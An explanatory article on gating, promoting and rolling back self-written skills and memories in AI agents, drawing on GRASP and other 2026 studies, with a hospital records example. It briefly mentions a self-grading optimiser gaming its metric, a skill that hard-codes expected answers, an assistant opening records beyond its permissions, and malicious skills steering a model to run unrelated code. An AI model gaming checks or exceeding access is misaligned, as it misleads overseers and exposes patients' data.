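# Approval and promotion of learned components in deployed AI agents

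## Learned components and the decision to put them into use

An AI agent is a language model running inside ordinary software. The software gives the model a task, then carries out the actions the model requests (a database query, a file edit, an outgoing message) and returns the results until the task ends. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and in most deployed agents the weights don't change after that. The prompts, memory, tools, skills and control code around the model, which engineers call the harness, can still change. The agent, or a second program acting on its behalf, can rewrite some of these parts using what happened in earlier runs. A prompt, memory entry or skill that is produced this way and affects later runs is a learned component.

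Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that revising an agent's harness avoids retraining, works with proprietary models whose weights the developer can't access, and produces text or code that a person can read and compare with the previous version. But the agent running in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in March, so somebody has to decide which changes go into live use, on what evidence and on whose authority.

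In an invented example, a doctor asks an AI assistant for a patient's potassium results from the past 24 hours. The assistant searches the hospital's electronic records for potassium but leaves out the date filter, and reports a value from the previous spring. The label for this failure, "date_filter_omitted", comes from *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing an agent's self-written skills on simulated hospital records. Moll and colleagues prefer such a label to "wrong answer" because it points to a remedy. Here the remedy is a skill, a reusable instruction that the agent loads when it works on that kind of task.

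### What can change, and how it reaches the model

A model responds to the text in its context window, which the harness assembles for each call. A file on disk affects the model only once its text, or the output of its code, enters that window.

The system prompt holds standing instructions and precedes every conversation, so an edit to it affects every task the agent does. Some agents load memory at the start of a session, and others search it for entries relevant to the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begins each session with a fresh context, then loads instructions that people have written and notes that the model has written from their corrections and preferences. It automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes. IBM's *ALTK Evolve* describes software that extracts general rules from finished runs, keeps the ones that score well on frequency,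 impact and confidence, and inserts the relevant ones when a new task calls for them. In the hospital, a memory entry might record that one ward writes times in 24-hour format.

Skills often load in stages. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the system prompt always includes each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. If a description matches the user's request, the model opens the file and reads the full instructions. A skill can also contain scripts, which the model runs, seeing only their output. The one-line description matters a good deal because the model uses it to decide whether to open the file. If the date-filter skill's description mentions "laboratory results" but omits "medication history", the model may never open the file for a question about medication, however good the instructions inside.

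The code for tools and control logic runs outside the context window, while the model sees a tool's name, its description and what it returns. An agent, or the program improving it, may rewrite the function that queries the record server or the logic that decides when to retry a failed query. Wei and colleagues therefore separate revisions to material that the model interprets from revisions to the parts that execute. They classify each revision by the role of the edited part, regardless of the language it is written in.

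Changes to an agent's text can have important effects, as an incident report from Anthropic suggests. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that staff added to the system prompt, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression (a task that the old version solves and the new one fails), and the change shipped on 16 April 2026. After users complained of worse results, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop on two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Employees wrote the instruction, but the model would have received it in the same way if an agent had written it.

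Three percent on one evaluation is a modest effect. Effects can be much larger on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Wei and colleagues reproduce results from a spreadsheet benchmark on which GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, rose from 29.9 percent to 77.6 percent after an optimiser revised its harness and added a skill. The more capable GPT-5.5 scored 37.4 percent with the initial harness. Revising the harness and adding the skill clearly raised the score more than switching models did, but the comparison does not hold cost equal, so it does not show which combination is better value for money.

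Text can do damage on the same scale. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills with no task or feedback to guide them. Agents using the rewritten skills did worse on every benchmark, and on one benchmark their scores fell by an average of 15 points after thirty rounds. The rewriting moved each skill closer to what the model would have written unaided, and the expert's specialized knowledge was lost first.

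Text instructions, such as those in a skill, make a behaviour more likely but, unlike code, do not guarantee it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's instruction files and notes as context that the model takes into account, and directs users who want to block an action regardless of the model's choice to a hook, which is code that runs before the action. Anthropic still advises users to treat a new skill like installing software and to inspect every file in it, because a malicious skill can steer the model into running code unrelated to the skill's stated purpose.

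### From failure to withdrawal

The date-filter skill begins as a candidate, a proposed new version of part of the agent. The version in use is called the incumbent. The skill can use the fixed layout that Moll and colleagues give their skills. The trigger is the condition for applying the skill (the request names a period of time), the rule is the action to take (put the start of the period into the search), and the verification step is a check on the results (every result has a date inside the period). A failed run and its corrected form follow as an example. The header records the version number, the kind of edit and the test score.

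In a hospital that took the matter seriously, the skill's life might run as follows.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A model reads the failed runs and writes the skill | The skill-writing model | The failed runs, the failure label, the model and its version |
| Test | Software runs the same tasks with and without the skill | A rule fixed in advance | The outcome of every task under both versions |
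| Approval | A clinician and the system's owner read the skill and the results | Those two people, by name | The exact text they approved, the date, their reasons |
| Promotion | A release script copies the skill into the live library | The owner | The library's new version number and the time |
| Monitoring | Staff review errors and a sample of answers | The owner, against limits set beforehand | Run logs that include the library version |
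| Withdrawal | The owner deletes the skill or restores an earlier library | The owner, or an automatic alarm | The reason, and the later components the skill may have influenced |

The test and the approval make up the gate, the procedure that decides whether a candidate goes live. The test needs to cover more than the failures that prompted the skill. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient has reacted badly to any antibiotic, and adds that she is asking because of a rash in the past week. If the new skill limits the search to the past seven days, the assistant misses a penicillin allergy recorded in 2009, which the incumbent would have found. Moll and colleagues guard against this by admitting an edit only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks no more than the incumbent already fails.

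The model that writes a skill should not also grade it. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe a Google tool in which one program proposes a fix, an independent service scores it, and a person approves it. They argue that an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric. However, their scoring service is also a set of models, and they advise users to trust changes in the score between runs more than any single score.

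Promoting a candidate is separate from keeping it on file. Many systems archive rejected or untested versions as material for later attempts, and an archived skill does not affect patients or doctors. Wei and colleagues use "self-evolution" for the updating itself, whether or not it helps, and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established.

Monitoring catches problems the test missed if the signal is strong enough. Anthropic had trouble detecting the effect of the April instruction because it was one of three changes that reached different users on different dates, and the early complaints looked much like the normal variation in user feedback. The company has since promised waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might make the agent less capable. A hospital could also release the skill gradually by running it on one ward first.

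Deleting a learned component's file may not be enough to withdraw it, because other components can depend on it. Suppose that while the date-filter skill was in use, the agent wrote a second skill for comparing medication lists, which assumes that earlier searches have already dropped old entries. The second skill belongs to the first one's lineage, the components written while the first was in the agent's context. Deleting the first skill leaves the second in place. Restoring the whole earlier library removes both, along with any useful skill learned since. Neither form of rollback cancels an order the assistant has already placed. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) coded 683 papers for their survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, and found little evidence on repairing such descendants, or on what happens when the agent starts learning again afterwards.

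### Training, held-out and final test tasks

Evaluating a learned component properly requires three sets of tasks. Runs on the training tasks produce the candidate component. Separate held-out tasks are used to judge it. The reported result comes from a final test set, which is not used to write or select anything.

A learned skill's score on its training tasks is weak evidence of its quality, as the date-filter skill shows. The skill-writing model was given the failed runs and possibly the expected answers, so it could write a skill that passes by stating the right potassium value for that one patient. A skill that recognises "past 24 hours" but fails on "since Monday" would also pass, as would a sound general rule, so the score can't be used to distinguish between them. It can't be used to detect regressions either, because the incumbent failed all of these tasks.

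Learned skills sometimes contain details from training. Moll and colleagues searched 106 learned libraries for answers and other values specific to particular tasks. They found thirty values from single training episodes, mostly timestamps but also one patient record number, that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. All thirty were in worked examples rather than freestanding rules, which is reassuring about those libraries.

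Held-out tasks remove this problem, but they become less reliable as they are reused. If the developer tries forty candidates on the same held-out tasks and keeps the best scorer, some of its lead is luck. If the results also guide the next round of proposals, the tasks start to serve as training tasks. Wei and colleagues note that keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the selection itself passes on information about them. Developers therefore need a final set of tasks that they use only after choosing a candidate. Moll and colleagues divided the 300 tasks of one hospital benchmark into 96 for development, 80 for choosing among saved versions of the library, 64 for a final test, and 60 of kinds absent from development. They ran the last two groups only after choosing a version. A hospital could instead freeze its library and test it on the requests that come in over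 the following month.

All three sets can still miss important problems if they resemble each other more than they resemble the agent's actual work. Anthropic's length limit passed every evaluation the company ran before release, but an evaluation run afterward exposed a problem with it.

### Helpful, safe and permitted

A gate may check whether a change helps, is safe, or is permitted, and evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others.

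The hospital can measure whether the date-filter skill helps by counting correct answers with and without it. Safety depends on rarer events. If one request in two hundred is about allergies, the skill could hide every old allergy and still raise the average score. The hospital therefore needs tests aimed at severe errors, and a limit on those errors that applies no matter how much the skill improves other answers.

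A learned skill can improve answers without harming patients and still violate access permissions. For example, the skill-writing model might discover that one search across the whole ward returns every recent result in a single call, from which the assistant can pick out the right patient. Even if the answers improve and no patient comes to harm, the assistant has opened records that the doctor asking has no right to see, because she is not treating those patients.

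Chen and colleagues write that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". In their formal description of an agent that updates itself, each candidate has a usefulness score and a separate condition representing the safety and authorisation evidence required before the system commits to it. They caution that meeting this condition shows compliance only with the controls someone thought to include. They also distinguish permission to store something from permission to act on it. The assistant may properly save a sentence from a patient's discharge letter. But if the sentence reads "always repeat the potassium test" and a later run treats it as an instruction, the assistant is acting on text that nobody authorised it to act on. If a regulator has certified the system, putting a new component into use may also require the regulator's permission, because the certificate may cover only the version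 that the regulator examined.

### Early systems

Wei and colleagues trace the idea of a system that rewrites itself to EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own rules of thumb, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Modern agents also rewrite themselves, but without requiring such a proof.

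Moll and colleagues review three influential systems from 2023 as background to their own. Reflexion had an agent write a critique of its failed attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager accumulated a library of reusable skills. ExpeL compared failed runs with successful ones to extract general rules, which a model could then endorse, edit or remove. None of the three tested a new lesson on held-out tasks to see whether it broke something that already worked. DSPy, also from 2023, treated the wording of prompts in a chain of model calls as a setting to optimise, and compared candidate wordings on held-out data. Much of the work from 2026 applies that comparison to the kinds of skills and memories that the other three systems added without it.

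### Kinds of evidence

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single step, for instance by running the same agent with and without a gate. Most of those available are 2026 preprints that use benchmarks, where the right answer is known and mistakes have no real consequences. Moll and colleagues say that clinical use would require clinicians to review each skill, a prospective comparison with current practice, and monitoring of live work, but they report none of these. Wen (2026) surveys the wider field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concludes that systems can retain useful changes, but that studies have not established that improvement reliably accelerates. He counts independent validation among the main constraints.

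Statistical and formal results hold when their assumptions do, but working systems often violate the assumption that each test uses fresh, independent tasks. Studies of products and reviewers are closer to real use. They can document which changes people approve and which errors they overlook, but seldom what would have happened under a different procedure. Laws and standards establish what a developer must do before and after a change, but whether compliance keeps the patient with the 2009 allergy safe is an empirical question.

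## Experiments that test each edit before admitting it

Testing every edit takes a lot of resources, so a developer needs to know how much of an agent's improvement comes from the testing and how much from the edits. The most detailed evidence comes from GRASP, a method Moll and colleagues published in May 2026. They trained the same agent with and without a gate that tests each edit before admitting it, and in some runs they carried out the tests but ignored the results. They also added the gate to five rival methods.

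Most of their experiments use the simulated hospital records of *MedAgentBench* (2025). Half of the 300 tasks only require the agent to look something up, and the other half require it to change a record, for example by placing an order. The agent reaches the records through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Software marks each task by comparing the agent's answer, or the order it tried to place, with a stored solution. No clinician judges whether the result would have been good for a patient, so the score measures only how reliably the agent operates the record system.

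The tasks fall into ten types: eight familiar ones that appear in training, and two new ones that Moll and colleagues kept back.

### How GRASP tests an edit

GRASP starts with an empty library and runs the agent on 96 training tasks in batches of 48. It goes through the full set five times, which gives it ten chances to edit the library.

After each batch, a model reads the failed runs and labels each one with its cause. GRASP groups the failures by label and, starting with the largest group, has the model write up to four candidate edits. An edit adds, changes or removes one skill. The library holds at most ten skills, so once it is full the model can add one only by removing another.

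GRASP then draws 36 tasks from earlier runs, 18 that the agent failed and 18 that it passed. It reruns the current library on all 36 to get a baseline, because the recorded results may come from an older version. It then runs each candidate on the same tasks.

Let F be the number of previously failed tasks that now pass (fixes), and R the number of previously passed tasks that now fail (regressions). F₀ and R₀ are the same counts for the current library. GRASP accepts a candidate only if

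(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

Suppose the current library scores 3 fixes and 2 regressions, and the model has proposed two edits, A and B.

| Library | Fixes (of 18) | Regressions (of 18) | Tasks solved (of 36) | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3 | 2 | 19 | | |
| With edit A | 8 | 2 | 24 | 5 | Accept |
| With edit B | 12 | 4 | 26 | 7 | Reject |

Edit B solves more tasks, but GRASP rejects it because it has two more regressions than the current library. In the hospital, the extra regressions could be two hidden allergies.

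Moll and colleagues describe the rule as admitting "no new regression", but the formula compares only the number of regressions, not which tasks regressed. If the current library fails two tasks in the baseline run, a candidate could repair both, break two others, including the search for an old penicillin allergy, and still pass with R = 2. A hospital could close this gap by listing tasks that no candidate may fail.

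If several candidates pass, GRASP selects the one with the largest net gain, counting a regression double when the agent sent a malformed request. If that candidate causes any regression, the model can narrow the skill's trigger once, and GRASP keeps the narrower version only if it scores higher.

In five training runs with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, GRASP accepted 16 percent of candidates and left the library unchanged after 36 percent of batches. The typical accepted edit had a net gain of about three tasks. Some smaller gains could be due to chance. *SAGE* (2026) addresses this problem by using a statistical test instead of a simple comparison of scores. GRASP may also use the same training task to judge one edit and to supply the failure that prompts another, but the reported scores come from separate final tasks.

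### How much the gate contributes

Moll and colleagues removed parts of GRASP one at a time and measured the result on 64 final tasks of familiar types, again with gpt-oss-120b. The figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated training runs.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6 ± 3.9 |
| Full GRASP | 88.8 ± 5.8 |
| No gate, up to four edits applied per batch | 63.5 ± 3.9 |
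| No gate, one edit applied per batch | 40.1 ± 11.3 |
| Tests run but ignored, model picks the edit | 70.8 ± 14.0 |
| Tests run but ignored, random pick | 67.2 ± 10.2 |
| Gate without the limit on regressions | 81.8 ± 1.8 |
| Gate that counts only fixes | 80.2 ± 13.7 |
| Gate, but skills can only be added | 80.2 ± 9.4 |

The gate clearly matters, since full GRASP scores 25 points higher than the version that applies up to four untested edits per batch. Extra computation alone does not explain GRASP's advantage, because the versions that used the same number of test runs but ignored the results still finished 18 to 22 points behind.

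Moll and colleagues also conclude that writing skills without validation is no better than having no skills. Their figures support this only for the version that applies one edit per batch. Applying up to four untested edits per batch raised the score by 23 points, almost half of GRASP's gain of 48. After training each version, Moll and colleagues also restored the saved library that had scored best on 80 validation tasks. This gave every version some protection from bad edits, so an agent with no check at all might do worse than the table suggests.

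It isn't clear why one untested edit per batch did so much worse than a random pick from four, when neither version used a test result. Perhaps a single proposal always addresses the most common failure, while a random pick spreads the edits over several causes. The difference could also be chance, because each version had only three training runs and the results varied widely.

Other experiments also support testing edits before admitting them. *Skill-V* (2026) tests a different gate on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Success rose from 75.0 percent without the gate to 95.3 percent with it, and nine of the 46 revisions admitted without the gate caused regressions. In *MedicalRSI*, Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026) had a small model write skills from its own failures while they trained it. Of the skills it wrote in the first five rounds, 29 percent made its results worse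 than having no skill. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also finds that libraries with a stronger admission check usually outperform libraries that accept whatever the agent proposes.

The size of GRASP's gain is harder to interpret because the agent started from a low score. With GPT-4.1 as the model, Moll and colleagues measured 45.5 percent without skills and 84.9 percent with GRASP. But *Medmarks* (2026) reports that an agent other researchers redesigned around the same model scored 91.0 percent before they gave it any memory and 98.0 percent after. In *Cura 1T* (2026), where models send requests to the record server as built-in function calls, the best frontier model used for comparison scored 93.7 percent. These scores don't come from the same 64 tasks, so the comparison is rough.

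Still, much of what GRASP learned appears to be what a good engineer would have put in the harness. One of its skills is to look up a patient's internal identifier before making any other request, and another is to include the time zone in dates. A hospital with a well-built harness would probably gain less than 48 points.

### The price of a tested library

For each batch of 48 training tasks, GRASP made 534 model calls, 411 of them to test candidates. A task takes about 2.4 calls, so judging one batch of edits required roughly 168 test runs, or nearly 1,700 over a full training run. Training produced a library of about five skills. The simplest rival methods, which write notes without testing them, needed 145 calls per batch.

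Savings during use offset some of this cost. A user pays on every task for the tokens a method adds to the agent's context. GRASP's library adds about 5,600, while four of the five rivals add between 34,500 and 53,100.

Tests can be smaller, at some risk. GRASP scored 82.3 percent with 16 test tasks instead of 36. Doubling the number to 72 brought no benefit, with a score of 86.5 percent and a standard deviation of over ten points. *SkillOpt* (2026) describes a similar gate with no separate limit on regressions. It saves effort by keeping a record of rejected edits and showing it to the model that writes the next ones, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. More testing, on the other hand, can keep out useless edits. In a simulation in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), requiring a candidate to win twice cut the acceptance rate for edits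 that changed nothing from 24–41 percent to 6–17 percent.

A hospital may spend more on preparing test tasks than on model calls. Each task needs a correct answer worked out in advance and a safe copy of the records to run on, both of which a benchmark already provides.

### Giving the gate to rival methods

If testing edits is what makes GRASP work, other methods should improve when they get the same gate. Moll and colleagues tried this with five of them:

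- Sequential memory adds a correction note after every failed task.
- Batch memory does the same once per batch.
- ExpeL extracts rules from past runs.
- SkillX extracts skills from successful runs.
- Evo-MedAgent stores past cases and general rules, and retrieves the relevant ones for each task.

Each method ran under three conditions: without the gate, with the gate and one proposal at a time, and with the gate and up to four proposals at a time. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved, first for familiar task types and then for new ones. With no skills, the agent solved 40.6% and 8.7%.

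| Method | No gate | Gate, one proposal | Gate, up to four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential memory | 41.2 / 16.7 | 45.6 / 17.3 | 49.2 / 15.0 |
| Batch memory | 34.4 / 13.0 | 49.4 / 13.7 | 62.2 / 22.0 |
| ExpeL | 49.1 / 12.0 | 52.2 / 12.0 | 55.9 / 13.3 |
| SkillX | 53.1 / 21.3 | 57.5 / 20.0 | 55.9 / 19.3 |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8 / 31.3 | 69.4 / 30.7 | 55.7 / 26.1 |
| GRASP | 40.1 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 50.9 | 88.8 / 56.3 |

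With one proposal at a time, every rival improved on familiar tasks by 1.6 to 15 points. None improved on new task types by more than a point, which is well within the variation between runs. GRASP gained 24 points on new task types from the same gate. More proposals helped batch memory, but Evo-MedAgent scored lower than it had without a gate.

Moll and colleagues infer that a gate produces skills that generalise only if the library it controls is small and the agent can change and remove entries. This is plausible, since useful advice is hard to find among the old notes in a long memory, but two of their own results don't fit this inference well.

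ExpeL already has a small, editable library of at most 20 rules, but with the gate and up to four proposals it still solved only 13.3 percent of new task types. When Moll and colleagues restricted GRASP to adding skills, it scored 80.2 percent on familiar types, higher than any rival with the gate. They don't report how that version did on new types, which is the result most needed to support the inference.

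The ExpeL result is weaker evidence than it looks. ExpeL used 114 model calls per batch for testing. If its runs were as long as GRASP's, rerunning the current library took about 88 of those calls, leaving enough to test about one candidate every three batches. Moll and colleagues explain that ExpeL's proposals often amounted to the same library, so the gate had few distinct options to compare.

The experiment therefore shows that the gate helps GRASP far more than it helps the other methods, but not which feature of GRASP is responsible. The fixed skill layout and the labelling of failures by cause could also explain the difference. Even without a gate, GRASP solved 27.2 percent of new types, three times the score with no skills, although that figure varied by 25 points between runs.

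Wang and colleagues, who did not develop GRASP, ran it on an extended version of the benchmark with 32 kinds of task, six of which they kept out of training. With Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, GRASP raised the score from 40.8 to 54.6 percent on familiar kinds and from 20.0 to 31.7 percent on new ones. On familiar kinds, it did better than the other published methods that leave the model's weights alone. On new kinds, it tied with Reflexion, from 2023, and trailed GEPA, a prompt optimiser, which reached 41.7 percent. Although Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and the 60 tasks of new kinds are too few to settle a ten-point difference, GRASP's large lead on new tasks did not reappear in their test.

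### Where gated skills help less

GRASP's results are mixed on MedAgentBench-v2, which has ten new task types with more steps and more safety rules. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61.1 to 76.9 percent on familiar task types and had the best score for three of the five models that Moll and colleagues tested. It made little difference for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which most often failed by running out of their eight permitted actions while paging through search results. No method taught them to avoid this.

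On the new task types in this benchmark, three of the five models did worse with GRASP's skills than with none. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 dropped two or three points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 83.6 to 67.0 percent, with large differences between runs. Every skill in those libraries had passed the regression test, but the test uses familiar tasks, so it can't detect damage to task types that weren't in training. An edit that passes alongside the current five skills also may not work alongside one added later.

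Outside medicine, the gain depended on how repetitive the work was. GRASP added 28 points on ALFWorld and 21 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Tasks in both follow recurring patterns, and software can easily check the results. GRASP added 5 points on database queries. On open-ended operating-system tasks, it added 0.9 points, less than the variation between runs. All of these tests are small, and ALFWorld's has only 20 tasks, so each task counts for five points.

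Skills can also do harm when the interface changes. FHIR-AgentBench also tests agents with questions about medical records, but its agent uses Python tools and answers in free text. Skills that GRASP learned on that benchmark raised the score from 51.5 to 58.2 percent, while skills from MedAgentBench lowered it to 47.2 percent because they led the agent to write requests in the wrong format. A hospital that changes its record software should expect the same problem, even if its patients and procedures stay as they were.

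Changing the model also affects how well a library works. When gpt-oss-120b used a library that GPT-5.4 had written, it solved 77.8 percent of new task types, compared with 56.3 percent using its own library, but its score on familiar types fell from 88.8 to 76.0 percent. GPT-5.4 did worse on both new and familiar types with the weaker model's library than with its own. Test results therefore apply to a library and a model together, and a developer who upgrades the model needs to run the tests again.

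Moll and colleagues state that the skills are not medical advice. One skill tells the agent to check that every patient with an active opioid prescription also has one for naloxone, which reverses an overdose. The drug codes in that skill are the benchmark's own, so an assistant that used them on real records could search for the wrong codes, find no opioids and report no problem. A clinician reading the skill might catch this error, but the benchmark's tests would not, because the codes are correct in the benchmark.

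### When the agent is already good

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tested a similar method on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, where there was much less room for improvement than GRASP had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71 to 78 percent of the held-out questions correctly before any changes.

Nakajima's software sorts the agent's failures by cause and edits the part of the agent that could be responsible. If the relevant passage was in the context and the agent still answered wrongly, a model writes an addition to the prompt. If the passage had dropped out for lack of space, the model changes how the agent ranks passages. Each candidate edit then goes through four checks: a scan of its code, a trial run in isolation, a test on the 50 questions that produced it, and a test on 100 held-out questions. To pass the last check, the edited agent only has to do no worse than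 the current one.

Accuracy on the held-out set rose in all five random splits of the questions, by 5 to 10 points in four and by 1 point in the fifth. Two of the gains are statistically significant when tested individually, but only one remains significant after correcting for the five tests.

Nakajima presents the held-out test as a filter for overfitted changes, which work on the questions that produced them and fail on others. Of 44 candidates, one failed the code scan, 27 failed the earlier test on their own 50 questions, and two failed on the held-out set. The remaining 14 went into use. Most rejected candidates failed to help, or did harm, even on the questions they were meant to fix, so they had not overfitted.

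This order of testing saves money because only 16 of the 44 candidates reached the held-out test. Each held-out test takes 200 answers, since the agent answers 100 questions with the change and again without it.

The held-out test also exposed overfitting that it couldn't remove. In an earlier run, a prompt addition raised accuracy by 18 points on the training questions and by 4 on held-out ones. The addition passed the test and went into use with instructions taken directly from particular training questions, including one about counting weddings. In another run, an accepted prompt told the model to use the most recent value whenever a fact had changed. Before the edit, the agent correctly answered how many times the user had worn a new pair of shoes, but it got the question wrong with the new rule because the right answer, six, required adding up several mentions.

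When Nakajima had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the edits, the gains on three of the five splits were within about a point of the original gains. On the other two splits, none of its edits passed the gate. In this small trial, using a weaker model to write gated edits led to missed improvements but no measured harm.

The lenient rule went wrong on the split where the final agent scored only 1 point above the original. The software promoted five prompt additions, one after another, and one change to the ranking. Compared with the agent just before each addition, held-out accuracy changed by +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points. Nakajima puts the random variation between runs at 2 to 4 points, so the last two additions probably did not help. The software used the same 100 questions to judge every promotion, and no final test set remained to check the outcome.

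GRASP's rule would have rejected the fourth addition, which fixed five answers and broke five. Its limit on regressions might also have rejected the third addition, the best of the series, which fixed thirteen and broke four. Nakajima instead suggests requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping once further promotions no longer yield gains larger than the noise.

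## Experiments on accumulated skills and memories, and on removing bad ones

GRASP's library never holds more than ten skills, so its results are weak evidence about an agent that keeps adding skills. In a growing collection, skills that each passed a test can conflict when the agent uses them together. A bad skill can also influence other skills the agent writes while using it, and those remain after someone deletes the bad one.

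### Skills that work alone and fail together

With the date-filter skill, the hospital assistant includes the start of the requested period in its search. Suppose it has also learned to drop all filters and search again whenever a search finds nothing, because narrow searches had missed results filed under unusual names. Each skill fixes real failures. But if a doctor asks for potassium results from the past 24 hours and nobody has taken a sample in that time, the filtered search finds nothing, the assistant searches again without the filter, and it again reports the value from the previous spring.

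Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, give a formal definition of such a conflict. Let R be the agent's success rate on held-out tasks with a given library. Adding a set of skills A to the library M yields a gain of

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M).

Skills a and b conflict if g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0. Testing a and b separately can't detect this conflict, and testing every pair soon becomes impractical because 37 skills form 666 pairs and 179 skills form 15,931. GRASP avoids part of the problem by accepting one edit at a time and testing it alongside everything already in the library. The risk is greater when an agent admits several skills from the same round after testing each only against the old library.

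Skills can also interfere with each other before the agent reads them, because a model chooses a skill by its description. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested libraries of 20 skills. Replacing unrelated skills with pairs that sounded alike but did different things, such as adding numbers and averaging them, cut selection accuracy by 18 to 30 percent. Larger libraries can also lower accuracy. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reproduces a test in which models chose the right skill at least 96 percent of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, but only 78 percent of the time from 128 and 64 percent from 256. But in *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the decline came between one skill and ten, with little change up to 30, and the usual error was to load no skill. The experiment stopped at 30, so it doesn't rule out a further decline in larger libraries.

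A better description is enough to resolve some of these conflicts. *Skill++* (2026) presents software that rewrites each new skill's description to distinguish it from similar skills already in the library. With the original descriptions, 70 percent of selection errors occurred because a similar, generic or duplicate skill took the place of the right one. Rewriting the descriptions nearly eliminated the cases where a similar new skill displaced an older one, and halved the cases where generic or redundant skills filled the available slots.

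### Verifier-as-Gatekeeper

Shang and colleagues designed a gate, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, to catch both bad skills and bad combinations. A new skill first goes into storage where the agent can't see it. It then has to pass four steps:

1. Software checks that the skill has the required fields, such as a name and a trigger.
2. The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the skill. The skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
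3. A language model reads the skill and looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
4. Software assembles a set from the surviving skills. It repeatedly tries the skill with the largest estimated gain and keeps it only if the whole set then scores higher.

The last step is a shortcut, since fifteen candidates can form 32,768 sets, far too many to test. It can miss a pair of skills that help only in combination, because neither would be added on its own. Shang and colleagues describe the first two steps as needing no calls to a language model, which can be true only of the scoring, because the agent attempting the held-out tasks is itself a language model. With the gated library, that agent used 0.8 to 0.9 million tokens per attempt in most rounds.

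They tested the gate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks with results checked by software. The agent learned skills from 50 of the tasks, the gate used 14, and the remaining 25 were kept for a final test. The agent, which ran on a model called Hy3, solved 46 percent of the 50 tasks with three handwritten skills and no learning. The table shows its results on those tasks during learning.

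| Round | Solved without gate (%) | Skills without gate | Solved with gate (%) | Skills with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 5 |
| 2 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 15 |
| 3 | 62 | 105 | 62 | 25 |
| 4 | 52 | 141 | 68 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 179 | 72 | 37 |

The two versions performed similarly for three rounds and then diverged. Between the second round and the fifth, the ungated agent's success rate on the 17 hardest tasks fell from 53 to 35 percent, a loss of three tasks. It also solved three fewer of the 31 tasks of medium difficulty. The gated agent reached 59 percent on the hardest tasks.

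Shang and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. Removing the held-out replay lowered the share of tasks solved by 10 percentage points, joint selection by 8, the language model's review by 4, and the format check by 2. Each task is worth two points, so the review made a difference of two tasks and the format check one. Without joint selection, the agent used 58 skills, all of which had passed the individual checks, and solved 64 percent of tasks instead of 72. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that acceptable skills can conflict, but it rests on a difference of four tasks.

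The ten points lost without individual replay are harder to explain, because joint selection also measures success on the held-out tasks. Perhaps the extra candidates gave bad skills more chances to pass by luck. Each set's score came from three attempts at 14 tasks, so one extra success, worth 2.4 points, was enough to admit a skill.

### How strong the evidence is

All the scores in the table come from the tasks that produced the skills, which inflates the gated agent's 72 percent. On the 25 final tasks, it solved 11 (44 percent), compared with 8 (32 percent) for the handwritten skills. Shang and colleagues give no score for the ungated library on those 25 tasks. The ungated agent's decline is more striking because it occurred on the tasks that produced its skills, where even skills that merely fitted those tasks should have kept the score high.

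The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues accept that no single round is conclusive and rely on the shape of the curves, which they say chance could not produce with 50 tasks. That claim is too strong, because they show only one five-round run of each version, and each round's library builds on the one before, so one unlucky batch of skills could lower every later score. The drop from 62 to 50 percent is six tasks, or 12 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 10 points if the tasks are treated as independent. The final gap between the two versions is 11 tasks, or 22 points, a little over two standard errors, so the evidence that the gate helped is stronger than the evidence that the ungated agent collapsed.

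Even the round in which the ungated agent peaked is uncertain. The scores that Shang and colleagues give by difficulty add up to 31 solved tasks in the second round and 30 in the third, but the published totals are 30 and 31.

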